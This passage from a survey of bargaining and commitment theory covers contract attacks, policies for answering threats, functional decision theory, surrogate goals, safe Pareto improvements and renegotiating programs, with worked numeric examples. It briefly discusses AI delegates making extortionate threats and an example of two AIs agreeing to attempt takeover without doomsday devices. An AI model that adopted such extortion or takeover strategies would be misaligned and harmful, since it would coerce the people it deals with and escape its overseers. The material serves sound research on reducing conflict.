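3. Otherwise, charge 1.

If another seller charges less than 1, Seller 1's price drops to 0, so the buyer can get the full value of 1 from her. The other seller sells nothing, because even his free popsicle would be worth at most 0.9 to the buyer. He would also earn nothing by charging 1, so he has no reason to disobey.

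Once all the others charge 1, the buyer gets nothing from any of them. She also gets nothing from seller 1, whether she pays the price or makes the side payment. She therefore has no reason to refuse the side payment, and seller 1 gets the full value of 1 without losing anything to fees. (The printed proof says at one point that obedient sellers charge 0, but the contract requires them to charge 1.)

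This equilibrium depends on ties. The buyer and the other sellers get 0 whether or not they obey, and if even one seller disobeyed, the buyer would get a free popsicle. But seller 1 can break the ties by giving up a little of her profit. With five sellers, for example, she could ask the buyer for 0.99 instead of 1 and give 0.04 to one of the four obedient sellers at random. The buyer then gains 0.01 by obeying, each of the other sellers expects 0.01, and seller 1 keeps 0.95.

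The order of commitment matters more than the ties. If the buyer could commit first, she could promise to buy from seller 2 unless seller 1 charged 0.01 or less. Seller 1 would charge 0.01 rather than sell nothing, and the buyer would keep 0.99.

The popsicle game is also a hard case for the baseline test. With three or more sellers, the buyer would get 0.81 if seller 1 disappeared, so seller 1's contract makes her worse off than she would be without seller 1. With only two sellers, removing seller 1 would give seller 2 a monopoly and leave the buyer with nothing. The contract therefore passes Frankfurt's version of the test, even though the buyer loses the 0.9 she would normally get. A designer who wants to protect competition should instead compare the result with that of the game without contracts.

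In 2024, Landis and Schwartzbach believed that nobody could yet carry out this attack, partly because most blockchains supported too limited a set of instructions. They published it as a warning, since players would have a strong incentive to use it if it became possible.

### Commitments that serve both cooperation and extortion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An AI system bound to erase private information can be trusted with it in a way a person can't. But the same ability could make extortion easier, for example by letting people use AI-controlled weapons to back up complicated demands.

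Even a promise can help an extorter. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until he pays, works better if the hacker can commit to restoring them. Suppose the target in the earlier example is certain to suffer the harm of 4 if he refuses, but thinks he may suffer it even if he pays 3. He pays only if he thinks the chance of harm after paying is below 1/4. A hacker who can prove that she will keep her word removes that risk. A rule that banned commitments to harm but allowed any commitment to refrain from harm would therefore still let extorters make their victims more willing to pay.

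States seem to face the same problem. According to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time, often because the targets expect to be punished even if they comply.

Automatic threats can also go off by mistake. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

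Someone who makes an automatic threat may have little reason to prevent such mistakes. If a delegate misreads one payment in ten as a refusal, the threatener loses 0.1 on average and the target loses 0.4. The target still pays, because he expects to lose 3.4 by paying and 4 by refusing.

Hammond and colleagues suggest restricting where AI systems can make commitments and keeping humans involved when the stakes are high. But some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, because a person who can cancel a mistaken threat may also be able to cancel a promise that the other side is relying on.

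They also suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations. An agent could still become known for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and avoid being punished later. Reputation is therefore likely to help cooperation more than extortion, although it does little to deter an agent that can extort a large amount once and then disappear.

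## Deciding how to answer a threat

In the example from the previous section, a threatener demands 3 units from a target and threatens an act that would leave her 1 unit worse off and him 4. If she has already committed herself to carrying out the threat, he loses less by giving in than by refusing. But she predicts his answer before deciding whether to threaten him. He therefore needs a policy for answering threats, and he should judge it by the threats it attracts or prevents as well as by its results against the threats he receives.

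### What each policy costs

| Policy | Threatener's average gain from a threat | Target's average loss if she makes it anyway | What she must know for the policy to deter her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 3 | 3 | Nothing would deter her |
| Yield just under 1/4 of the time | Just under 0 | 3.75 | How often he yields |
| Always refuse | −1 | 4 | That he will refuse |
| Refuse, and do half the harm back to her | −3 | 4, plus the cost of retaliating | That he will refuse and retaliate |

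Always giving in keeps the loss from each threat low but makes every threat profitable. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the strongest reputational effect is that giving in encourages others to extort the target too. He loses 1 unit more by refusing than by giving in, and would lose at least 3 units to a later threat of the same kind. Refusing in public is therefore worthwhile if every three refusals prevent more than one further threat.

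The threatener breaks even if her target yields a quarter of the time. At that rate he loses 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.75, only slightly less than the 4 he loses by always refusing. He saves more when the demand is small. If she asks for 1 unit, he can yield just under half the time and still make the threat unprofitable, which reduces his loss from 4 to about 2.5. In general, if the threatener loses c by carrying out the threat and demands D, the threat is unprofitable when he yields less than c/(c + D) of the time.

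To use this formula, the target has to know the threatener's payoffs. If carrying out the threat would lower her payoff by only 0.2, yielding a quarter of the time would give her an average gain of 0.6. Mikhail Samin's 2024 post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to simply refuse.

Retaliation raises the threatener's costs. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes committing to do any aggressor half as much harm as they did. In the example, carrying out the threat would then cost her 3 instead of 1, and the target could yield almost half the time without making the threat profitable. But this improves on yielding a quarter of the time only if retaliating costs him less than 0.5. Retaliation can also escalate. If each keeps returning half of the harm just received, he loses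 5.33 in total, and she loses 2.67 on top of the 1 she loses by carrying out the threat.

Every policy that involves refusing has the same weakness, which is that he would do better by paying once she has bound herself. She has to believe that he will refuse anyway, so he needs a contract that she can read before she commits. Alternatively, he could change what he wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI could publicly alter its goals so that giving in to blackmail is very bad for it. If such a change made paying 2 units worse for him, he would lose 5 by paying and 4 by refusing, so he would refuse even without a contract.

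Suppose a target who always pays would receive every possible threat, and a share s of those threats would come whatever his policy. He loses an average of 4s per possible threat if he refuses and 3 if he pays, so refusing is better if s is below 3/4, which means it prevents more than a quarter of the threats. If the harm were 1,000 times the demand, refusing would have to prevent more than 99.9 per cent of them.

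Refusing may prevent very few threats if the threatener can't tell which targets will refuse. Experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimate a baseline payment rate of about 30 per cent in ransomware extortion. At that rate, the threat in the example earns an average of 0.2, so it is worth making against everybody. Those who refuse lose 4, those who pay lose 3, and both groups are threatened equally often. Refusing then mostly helps other targets, by lowering the payment rate.

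The same experts think that payment depends mainly on the victim's finances, backups, insurers' guidance and company policy. Backups are especially useful because they reduce the harm from refusing. If they reduce it from 4 to 2, the victim refuses a demand for 3 even without a commitment. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) describes earlier work that used models of kidnapping to study such choices. Selten's model helped to find the attacker's best ransom, and Lapan and Sandler's helped to determine whether victims should invest in deterrence.

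### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

A player can respond to unfair offers in a similar way. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which the players get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. Suppose player 2 will agree only to a deal worth 9 to player 1 and 14 to player 2. Yudkowsky thinks player 1 should refuse, because otherwise anyone who could read her code would offer her only deals like this one.

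But player 2 may honestly believe that (11, 13) is fair. In that case, Yudkowsky thinks they can settle on (10, 11). Player 1 still considers this unfair but can accept it, because player 2 gets less than the 12 she would have had under player 1's standard and so gains nothing by holding a different one. Player 2 can accept it for the same reason, since player 1 gets less than the 11 that her standard would have given.

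Yudkowsky later suggested accepting unfair offers at random, which doesn't require an intermediate deal. In the example on the reference page *ultimatum game*, one player proposes a division of $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. If the responder thinks $5 each is fair, she accepts an offer of $4 about 83 per cent of the time. The proposer then expects $4.98, slightly less than he would get by offering $5. A commenter on Samin's post had suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, which is 40 per cent here. This also makes $5 the best offer, but it wastes much more money when the players disagree about what is fair.

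In the two-plan game, suppose player 2 thinks (6, 3) is fair and player 1 demands (8, 2). If player 2 accepts with probability q, player 1 expects 8q, so any q below 3/4 makes the demand worse for player 1 than asking for 6. If q is just under 3/4 and player 1 makes the demand anyway, player 2 expects just under 1.5, which is less than the 2 she would get by always accepting but more than the 0 from always refusing.

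The calculation assumes that a rejection ends the talks. If player 1 can demand (8, 2) and then fall back on (6, 3), she expects 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5. Player 2 should then always reject the first demand, because player 1 gains from any chance that player 2 will accept it. Samin suggests rejecting all the early offers and randomising only over the last one. But a player may improve her offer because she has learned something new, which is hard to distinguish from a bargaining tactic.

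### When both sides apply their own standard

Two players who follow this policy lose something whenever they disagree about what is fair. The table shows roughly what they can expect in the two-plan game if one proposes the outcome she thinks is fair and the other accepts just rarely enough to make the proposal unprofitable.

| What the players think is fair | Player 1 proposes | Player 2 proposes | Each gets what the other thinks is fair for her |
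|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Nash, (6, 3). Player 2: Kalai-Smorodinsky, (5.33, 3.33) | (5.33, 2.67) | (4.8, 3) | (5.33, 3) |
| Player 1: utilitarian, (8, 2). Player 2: egalitarian, (4, 4) | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |

When the disagreement is small, the players lose about a tenth of their payoffs, far less than they would lose by punishing each other as bullies. When it is large, they reject half of all proposals, and neither gets more than she would have by giving in.

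The last column shows a variant that Stuart Armstrong proposed in reply to Yudkowsky's post. It is at least as good for both players as either kind of random acceptance. In the first row, their delegates could produce its outcome by deliberately mismatching one time in eighteen. However, each player's payoff now depends only on the other's idea of fairness, so player 1 could announce a standard that gives player 2 almost nothing without lowering its own payoff. Yudkowsky's version discourages this because a more selfish standard lowers the payoff of the player who adopts it.

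One commenter called that penalty "pure blackmail". By the tests in the previous section, whether that is accurate depends on the default. If the players would otherwise mismatch, player 2's refusal leaves player 1 no worse off than she would have been without player 2, so it is hard bargaining. If both could have expected the coin toss, player 2's refusal of it to get something better looks much more like a threat.

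Players may also decline to use such a procedure. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) imagines an AI called Clippy that expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down if the only alternative is a serious conflict. A procedure that makes disagreement less harmful would encourage Friendly to demand more, so Clippy declines to use it. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure, which may be difficult.

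### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

Once a threat has arrived, causal decision theory recommends that the target pay, because it judges an act by what it would cause from then on. Functional decision theory compares what would happen if the target's decision procedure gave different answers, both in his own head and in the mind of anyone predicting him. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) with the following case.

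A blackmailer has written a program that will publish damaging information unless her target sends her $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. If he reasons causally, he will pay once the program is running, and she can predict this, so she starts it. She wouldn't start it if he were someone who would refuse even then.

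The argument survives some errors. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09 per cent of the time, he loses $900 on average, while someone who always pays loses $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1 per cent, paying is the better policy. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which the target should pay, but a refuser would then lose only $110, so this is probably a slip for 0.11 per cent.)

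The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone already facing blackmail can no longer choose not to face it. If they can avoid ruin by paying $1, and will never be in such a situation again, Schwarz thinks they should obviously pay. He accepts that an engineer might want to build an agent that refuses, but thinks this doesn't make refusal rational when the threat comes. He would prefer to build an agent that reasons causally but cares what happens to others. He also points out that causal reasoners with a vengeful streak rarely face blackmail, since they would rather suffer the harm than submit.

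The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating functional decision theory as a theory of commitment instead of a rival theory of choice. Someone writing a delegate's contract can accept this without settling the philosophical dispute, because she chooses the terms before any threat arrives. At that point, causal decision theory also recommends binding the delegate to refuse to give in, if this will deter enough threats.

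But a principal should install the refusal before anyone else can copy the delegate's code. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), describe a researcher who can cause a market crash that would cost an AI system and himself $150 million each, and who demands $100 million to prevent it. He has already obtained the system's original code and uses it to predict whether the system will bind itself to refuse. A system that reasons causally will not bind itself, because doing so now can't affect the copy he has read. It would even pay up to $49 million to avoid being bound.

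### Threateners who ignore the refusal

A threatener can make the same argument for herself. If targets give in to threateners who can't back down, she should bind herself without learning the target's policy. In the table below, her payoff comes first.

| | He refuses everyone | He yields only to threateners who bound themselves without looking |
|---|---|---|
| She looks, and threatens only if he would yield | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
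| She binds herself without looking | (−1, −4) | (3, −3) |

The exception in the right-hand column never hurts the target once the threatener has chosen, and it saves him 1 unit if she has bound herself. But if she thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that he will make the exception, she does best by not looking. To deter threateners who don't look, a target has to refuse them too, and he loses 4 units whenever he meets one. DiGiovanni argues that the target can't assume she will adapt to his policy, since he has deliberately avoided adapting to hers.

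The best reply is that binding oneself blindly also has to benefit the threatener. If most targets make no exceptions, a threatener who does it loses 1 unit most of the time, and threateners who learn from experience will stop. Targets could also help each other by refusing together. But a commenter on Samin's post points out that other asymmetries may favour threateners, and nobody has shown which side has the advantage. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but doesn't think this argument guarantees it.

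Another commenter asks what a driver should do when a boulder rolls towards her. She should obviously swerve, but then threateners have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replies that she should ask whether swerving makes boulders more likely. Swerving has no effect on natural boulders, but it encourages people who roll them to make her swerve. The same reasoning applies to a representative with no authority to negotiate. The target should respond to whoever sent the representative and chose the representative's instructions.

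Mistaken or malicious threateners are harder to deter. A threatener who has misread the target's contract will threaten him however firm he is, so he can only make the contract easier to read and count the remaining errors in the share s. A malicious threatener might gain 1 unit from harming him instead of losing 1. Refusal alone doesn't deter her, but a commitment to inflict half the harm on her in return would, because carrying out the threat would then leave her with −1. If he can't retaliate and is sure that she would have harmed him anyway, he may do better by paying. But a policy of paying malicious threateners gives others a reason to act as if they were malicious.

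Someone who refuses threats can also mistake a reasonable demand for one. A commenter on Samin's post warns against ignoring a bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* asks how to distinguish a player who insists on $80 of a shared sum from one who reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a $3.95 coffee until the customer pays. As *ultimatum game* observes, if players always refused less than they considered fair, two players could end up with nothing because one thought $5 was fair and the other $4.99.

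The best reply is to use different policies for different demands. The target can always refuse demands that fail the no-response test, where the threatener would carry out the act only to influence him. He can use random acceptance when the dispute is about how to share a gain. The bank's demand passes the test because the bank would repossess the house to recover its money. In the two-plan game, a player 2 who favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would accept (6, 3) almost 89 per cent of the time and expect about 2.67 units, instead of losing everything over a disagreement about 0.33 units.

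### Rules against threats

Targets don't have to rely on their own policies if courts, or the operators of a contract system, make threats less profitable by refusing to enforce any contract that binds a delegate to carry one out. The threatener in the example would then drop her threat if the target refused, because she would lose 1 by carrying it out. This doesn't help when the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat, or against programs that run without anyone's permission.

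They could also refuse to enforce the target's promise to pay, as courts often do when somebody signs an agreement under duress. That protects a target who promises to pay later, but not one who hands over the money immediately.

A ban on blackmail punishes the threatener for making the demand, even if the act she threatens would be legal by itself. If she is sure that the target will pay, the expected fine has to exceed 3 to deter her. If only 30 per cent of targets pay, an expected fine of just over 0.2 is enough. If one threat in ten is discovered, the actual fine has to be more than 30 in the first case and slightly more than 2 in the second. A ban therefore works much better when many targets already refuse. It may work poorly against blackmailers who threaten to reveal a secret, because reporting the threat could expose the secret too.

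If the target is fined 2 for paying, paying costs him 5 instead of 3, so he refuses, and threateners know that he will. But a target who is threatened anyway now loses 4 instead of 3, and some targets will pay secretly.

Principals can also limit what their delegates may commit to. If a delegate cannot bind itself to any act that harms the other side, it cannot make the threats in these examples. But many cooperative agreements also depend on punishment. In the divorce example, the spouses cooperate because each flexible lawyer will be aggressive towards a tough one. If lawyers could only promise to cooperate, a spouse who switched to aggression would get 4 instead of 3.

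Samin thinks punishments meant only to deter crime wouldn't work on smarter agents, although it would still make sense to jail people to stop them from committing more crimes. A commenter replies that the state has an interest in carrying out its punishments because they discourage others. If everyone refused to respond to deterrence, a society would be rid of extortion, but it would also lose an easy way to enforce its laws.

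A narrower rule could ban only punishments that leave the punisher worse off than not punishing. It would still allow the flexible lawyers, since being aggressive towards an aggressive opponent gives their clients 1 instead of 0. But it would give player 2 a reason to refuse the coin toss in the two-plan game. If she refused to sign the contract for it and committed to Y, the rule would stop player 1 from punishing her at player 1's own expense. Player 1 would then do best by choosing Y too, and player 2 would get 5 instead of 3.5.

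A better rule would allow punishments that also lower the punisher's payoff, but limit their size. Player 1 could go along with Y just under 70 per cent of the time, which would leave player 2 with slightly less than the 3.5 she would get from the coin toss and player 1 with about 1.4. The harsher punishment from the commitment folk theorem would leave player 2 with 1.43 and player 1 with only 0.57. The rule would have to specify the agreement it protects, because the same clause written to protect plan X would let player 1 punish player 2 for asking for the coin toss.

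## Reducing the harm when bargaining fails or a threat is carried out

Even careful players will sometimes make incompatible demands, and a target who refuses a threat will sometimes suffer the threatened harm. Players can prepare by agreeing in advance to replace the worst outcomes with milder ones. For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war over a territory could avoid the losses from fighting by holding a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as war would.

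DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) use this example in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* to illustrate a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). An SPI is a change to how players play a game that leaves all of them at least as well off as in the original game, however they would have played it.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced SPIs with a story about two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country sends either an army or only its leader, and either demands the desert or refrains. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs:

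| | Army, demands | Army, refrains | Leader, demands | Leader, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demands | (−3, −3) | (2, 0) | (5, −5) | (5, −5) |
| Army, refrains | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (5, −5) | (5, −5) |
| Leader, demands | (−5, 5) | (−5, 5) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Leader, refrains | (−5, 5) | (−5, 5) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

Each country does better by sending an army, whatever the other does, so both will send one. If both also demand the desert, they go to war and get (−3, −3).

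The countries delegate the decision to expert commissions. Neither government knows what the commissions will do or how likely a war is, but the governments can change the instructions. Both tell their commissions to send only the leader, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were worth −3 to each side. The commissions now face the same choice between demanding and refraining as before, with the same payoffs. If they would have gone to war under the original instructions, both leaders now demand the desert, and each country gets 1. If only one commission would have demanded the desert, that commission's country still gets it.

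In Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, a new game is an SPI on the original if every principal is certain to get at least as much from the delegates' play of the new game as from their play of the original. The argument needs two assumptions about the delegates:

- They never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
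- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scales of the payoffs.

In the Demand Game, the first assumption reduces the original game to the four outcomes in which both countries send armies. The second matches each of these with an outcome in which both send leaders. *Safe (Pareto) improvements in binary constraint structures* (2025) studies longer chains of this kind. If we can infer the outcome of a second game from that of the first, and the outcome of a third from that of the second, we can compare the first game with the third without knowing how the players will resolve any of them.

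Neither assumption concerns who should get the desert, so the countries can adopt the new instructions without agreeing on a fair division. They also don't need to estimate the risk of war, because the new instructions are at least as good for both countries whatever the probabilities are. If each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, for instance, each country's expected payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1.

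A country that followed the new instructions alone would send an undefended leader to meet an army, so each contract must depend on the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a contract that tells the delegate to play the new game if the other side has an identical contract, and otherwise to send the army and demand the desert. They prove that such contracts can make any SPI an equilibrium if the original game would give each player at least her security level.

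The second assumption is easier to dispute. It holds if the commissions care only about the payoffs in their instructions. But a commission that cares about its country might notice that a clash no longer means war, and so demand the desert more often.

### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one player can bring about an SPI alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. The robots are more effective on the same project, but the players disagree about which one. Robot 1 also has a reason to steal a shared resource, so robot 2 guards it, which slows both robots down. Player 1 can make both players better off by forbidding her robot to steal.

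However, this would also change how much player 1 gains from each project, and player 2 might worry that the robots will settle on player 1's favourite more often. Player 1 therefore has her robot value the projects as if it were still stealing.

A surrogate goal uses the same idea to protect a principal from threats. It is an added goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about, and thwarting it does not harm the principal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed such goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

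The earlier example, in which a threatener demands 3 units from a target, shows how this could work. Suppose the target gives his delegate a new goal, which is to stop the threatener from burning a certain sum of her own money, worth 0.9 units to her. The delegate responds to a threat to burn the money exactly as it would to a threat of the real harm. If it gives in 30 per cent of the time, the results are as follows:

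| | Threat of the real harm | Threat to burn her money |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to her of carrying it out | 1 | 0.9 |
| Harm to the target if she does | 4 | 0 |
| Her average gain from the threat | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| The target's average loss | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The threatener prefers to threaten to burn the money because burning it is slightly less bad for her than harming the target. The target still loses 3 whenever his delegate pays, but he no longer suffers the harm when the delegate refuses.

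The lower cost also makes threats slightly more attractive, but the target can offset most of this by having his delegate give in to the new threat 29 per cent of the time instead of 30. The threatener's average gain is then 0.23, so she still prefers to burn the money but has little extra reason to threaten at all.

If she doubts that the delegate really cares about the money, she will need a larger discount. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on SPIs suggests compensating threateners for this risk. But if burning the money lost her only 0.5, a threat would be worth making whenever the chance of payment was above 1/7, compared with 1/4 for the real harm. A surrogate goal that needs a large discount to overcome doubt can therefore attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. It also does nothing against a malicious threatener who enjoys causing the real harm.

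The agenda points out that a delegate only has to concede to the substitute threat as often as it would have conceded to the original. This is probably safer than changing the delegate's preferences in general, because a delegate that truly hated money being burned might spend its principal's resources to prevent it.

### A token game for a disputed seaway

Proving that a delegate acts on altered payoffs can be difficult, and is perhaps impossible if the delegate is human or the principal plays directly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore looks for SPIs that rely only on promises others can check afterwards from the players' actions.

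In their example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each country can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy:

| | Player 2 announces | Player 2 sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 announces | (2, 2) | (0, 5) |
| Player 1 sends its navy | (5, 0) | (−10, −10) |

Each country can also claim the entire seaway, including the part in the other's territory. Neither would do so on its own, because it always does better by claiming only the disputed part. But if both claim everything and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other loses 1, for a total payoff of 7, the highest possible.

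Each country may expect the other to back down, leaving it with 5. No agreement on a single outcome or lottery could give both countries that much. They can still improve on the original game by playing a token game. Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. Before writing, they promise to act on the results in this way:

| What they wrote | What they do | Payoffs |
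|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 80%: both claim everything, and a fair coin decides which one sends its navy; 20%: both announce a claim to the disputed part | (3.2, 3.2) |
| Only player 1 "navy" | Both claim everything; player 1 sends its navy with probability 2/3, and otherwise player 2 does | (5, 2) |
| Only player 2 "navy" | The same with the countries reversed | (2, 5) |
| Both "navy" | 50%: war over the disputed part; 50%: both announce a claim to it | (−4, −4) |

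Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2. This change of scale doesn't affect which risks a country would take, and the second assumption implies that the countries will write down what they would have done in the original game. Whatever they write, neither ends up with less than before.

(Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 as the payoff when both write "navy", which a 5/8 chance of war would give. Their formula requires −4. With −5.5, each country would write "navy" 19 per cent of the time in the mixed equilibrium, compared with 23 per cent in the original.)

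In that equilibrium, the token game lowers the chance of war from 5.3 to 2.7 per cent and raises each country's expected payoff from 1.54 to 2.92. The countries can use public random numbers to draw the lotteries, so any observer can tell whether they kept their promises. A court or the fear of a bad reputation might then be enough to make them keep those promises.

This kind of token game can't help in the two-plan game. Plans X and Y are efficient, so a safe improvement has to leave (8, 2) and (2, 5) unchanged. The only change of scale that keeps both 8 and 2 fixed for player 1 leaves all of player 1's payoffs the same, and the same goes for player 2's 2 and 5. A mismatch would therefore still give (0, 0). The seaway is different because the original (5, 0) was inefficient and could be raised to (5, 2).

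Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can credibly reveal what they would have done and jointly promise to do something else. An SPI then exists whenever, after we remove the actions that no sensible player would choose, the players might otherwise reach an inefficient outcome. The two-plan game meets this condition because a mismatch is inefficient.

How hard it is to find an SPI depends on the type of promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a fast method for token games with lotteries, but show that the problem is NP-complete if players can only promise to avoid certain actions. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding SPIs that change the delegates' instructions is also NP-complete.

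### Programs that renegotiate a failure

DiGiovanni and colleagues study players who choose whatever seems best given their beliefs about each other, which may be wrong. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action.

Their example is the Scheduling Game, in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The principals meet only if both assistants choose the same slot. Slot 1 gives payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3) and slot 3 gives (1, 1).

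The assistants can fail to agree even though they can read each other's code. Suppose each principal expects the other's program to demand its favourite slot unless it faces a program that never gives way. Each principal's best reply is then to submit such a program. If both do, one program chooses slot 1, the other chooses slot 2, and the meeting doesn't happen.

A renegotiation program adds a second stage:

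1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it follows its default instructions.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it carries out its part. Otherwise, it follows its default.

In the Scheduling Game, both programs could replace any clash with slot 3. The improved outcome can still be a conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half of the influence over those values. The other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs could make the same demands but agree that, if talks fail, both will attempt to take over without using doomsday devices.

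DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player never expects to lose by adding a renegotiation stage to her program, as long as she is certain that others won't punish her for it. More precisely, she must believe that if the two programs don't renegotiate, the other player's program will respond to hers as it would have responded to her default program.

The players still have to choose the same improvement. In the two-plan game, player 1 could propose replacing a mismatch with plan X, and player 2 could propose plan Y. Both proposals are safe improvements on (0, 0), but if each player accepts only her own, they still get (0, 0). Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

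### The Pareto meet minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial solution in which each program lists all the improvements it would accept. If the lists overlap, the players use a fixed rule to select an outcome that is efficient among those on both lists. The players must use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because each can get the same results under any rule by changing her list.

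The next step is to work out what a player can safely put on her list. In the two-plan game, each player gets at least 2 from every efficient outcome. The pair of these minimum payoffs, (2, 2), is the Pareto meet minimum.

After a mismatch, player 1 can add to her list every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 2 and herself between 2 and 8. None of these gives player 2 more than she would get by accepting plan X. Player 2 can likewise add every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 2 and herself between 2 and 5. The two additions have only (2, 2) in common, so the players get (2, 2) if nothing else is on both lists. Their delegates can produce this outcome with the lottery described earlier, which includes a deliberate mismatch half the time.

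Each player's list has to depend on the other player's list. Suppose player 2 would have accepted (4, 1.5). If player 1 always listed (2, 2), the rule might select it, and she would get 2 instead of 4. She should therefore add the new outcomes only if they improve on what the two lists would otherwise have produced.

The main theorem says that, whatever program a player is considering, she never expects to lose by extending its list in this way. If all players do so, each gets at least her payoff in the Pareto meet minimum. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe this as each player getting no less than her least preferred trade outcome. The theorem doesn't require the players to predict each other correctly, but it does require two further assumptions:

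- A player who is indifferent between a shorter and a longer list chooses the longer one.
- Each player is certain that the other won't respond to the longer list by withdrawing outcomes from her own.

The second assumption is plausible because player 1's additions don't offer player 2 anything better than complete surrender would. Player 2 seems to have nothing to gain by punishing her for them.

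More generous fallbacks don't have this protection. Suppose player 1 insists on X but offers the (6, 3) lottery as a fallback. Player 2 then does better by insisting and getting 3 than by giving way and getting 2. Player 1 gets 6 instead of a chance at 8, so the offer lowers her expected payoff if she thought player 2 was more than 75 per cent likely to give way without it. With a fallback of (2, 2), player 2 gains nothing by refusing to give way.

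Letting the players renegotiate repeatedly doesn't guarantee much more. Suppose they have ten rounds and must improve on the previous result in each. Each player expects that, by the last round, the other will accept an outcome just short of the one she herself likes best. So each concedes only a hundredth of a unit per round, and they finish with (2.1, 2.1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, some beliefs satisfy their assumptions and leave the players arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum.

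### When players foresee the fallback

An SPI is safe only for a given set of original strategies. If players demand more because failure has become less harmful, they can end up worse off than if the SPI had never been available.

The choice between insisting and compromising in the two-plan game shows how. With (2, 2) in place of (0, 0), the payoffs are as follows:

| | Player 2 compromises | Player 2 insists on Y |
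|---|---|---|
| Player 1 compromises | (6, 3) | (2, 5) |
| Player 1 insists on X | (8, 2) | (2, 2) |

In the original mixed equilibrium, each player insists half the time, which gives expected payoffs of (4, 2.5). If they keep insisting half the time, the fallback raises their expected payoffs to (4.5, 3).

But now, if player 2 compromises, player 1 gets 8 by insisting instead of 6 by compromising. If player 2 insists, player 1 gets 2 either way. Insisting can't hurt her, and it helps if there is any chance that player 2 will compromise. The same is true of player 2. If both players see this, both insist and get (2, 2). The theorem still holds, since neither gets less than 2, but player 1 gets 2 units less and player 2 gets half a unit less than they would with no fallback.

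A weaker fallback has the same problem to a lesser degree. If a clash gave (1, 1), each player would insist two thirds of the time in the new mixed equilibrium. Bargaining would fail 44 per cent of the time instead of 25, and the expected payoffs would fall to (3.33, 2.33). Conflict would rise because a clash would be less bad for the players, just as it fell earlier when insisting carried a larger penalty.

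The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises a 2026 post arguing that people who study bargaining are too quick to assume that agents play an equilibrium. That criticism might weaken the argument about the (1, 1) fallback, but not the one about (2, 2), where insisting is at least as good as not insisting, whatever a player believes.

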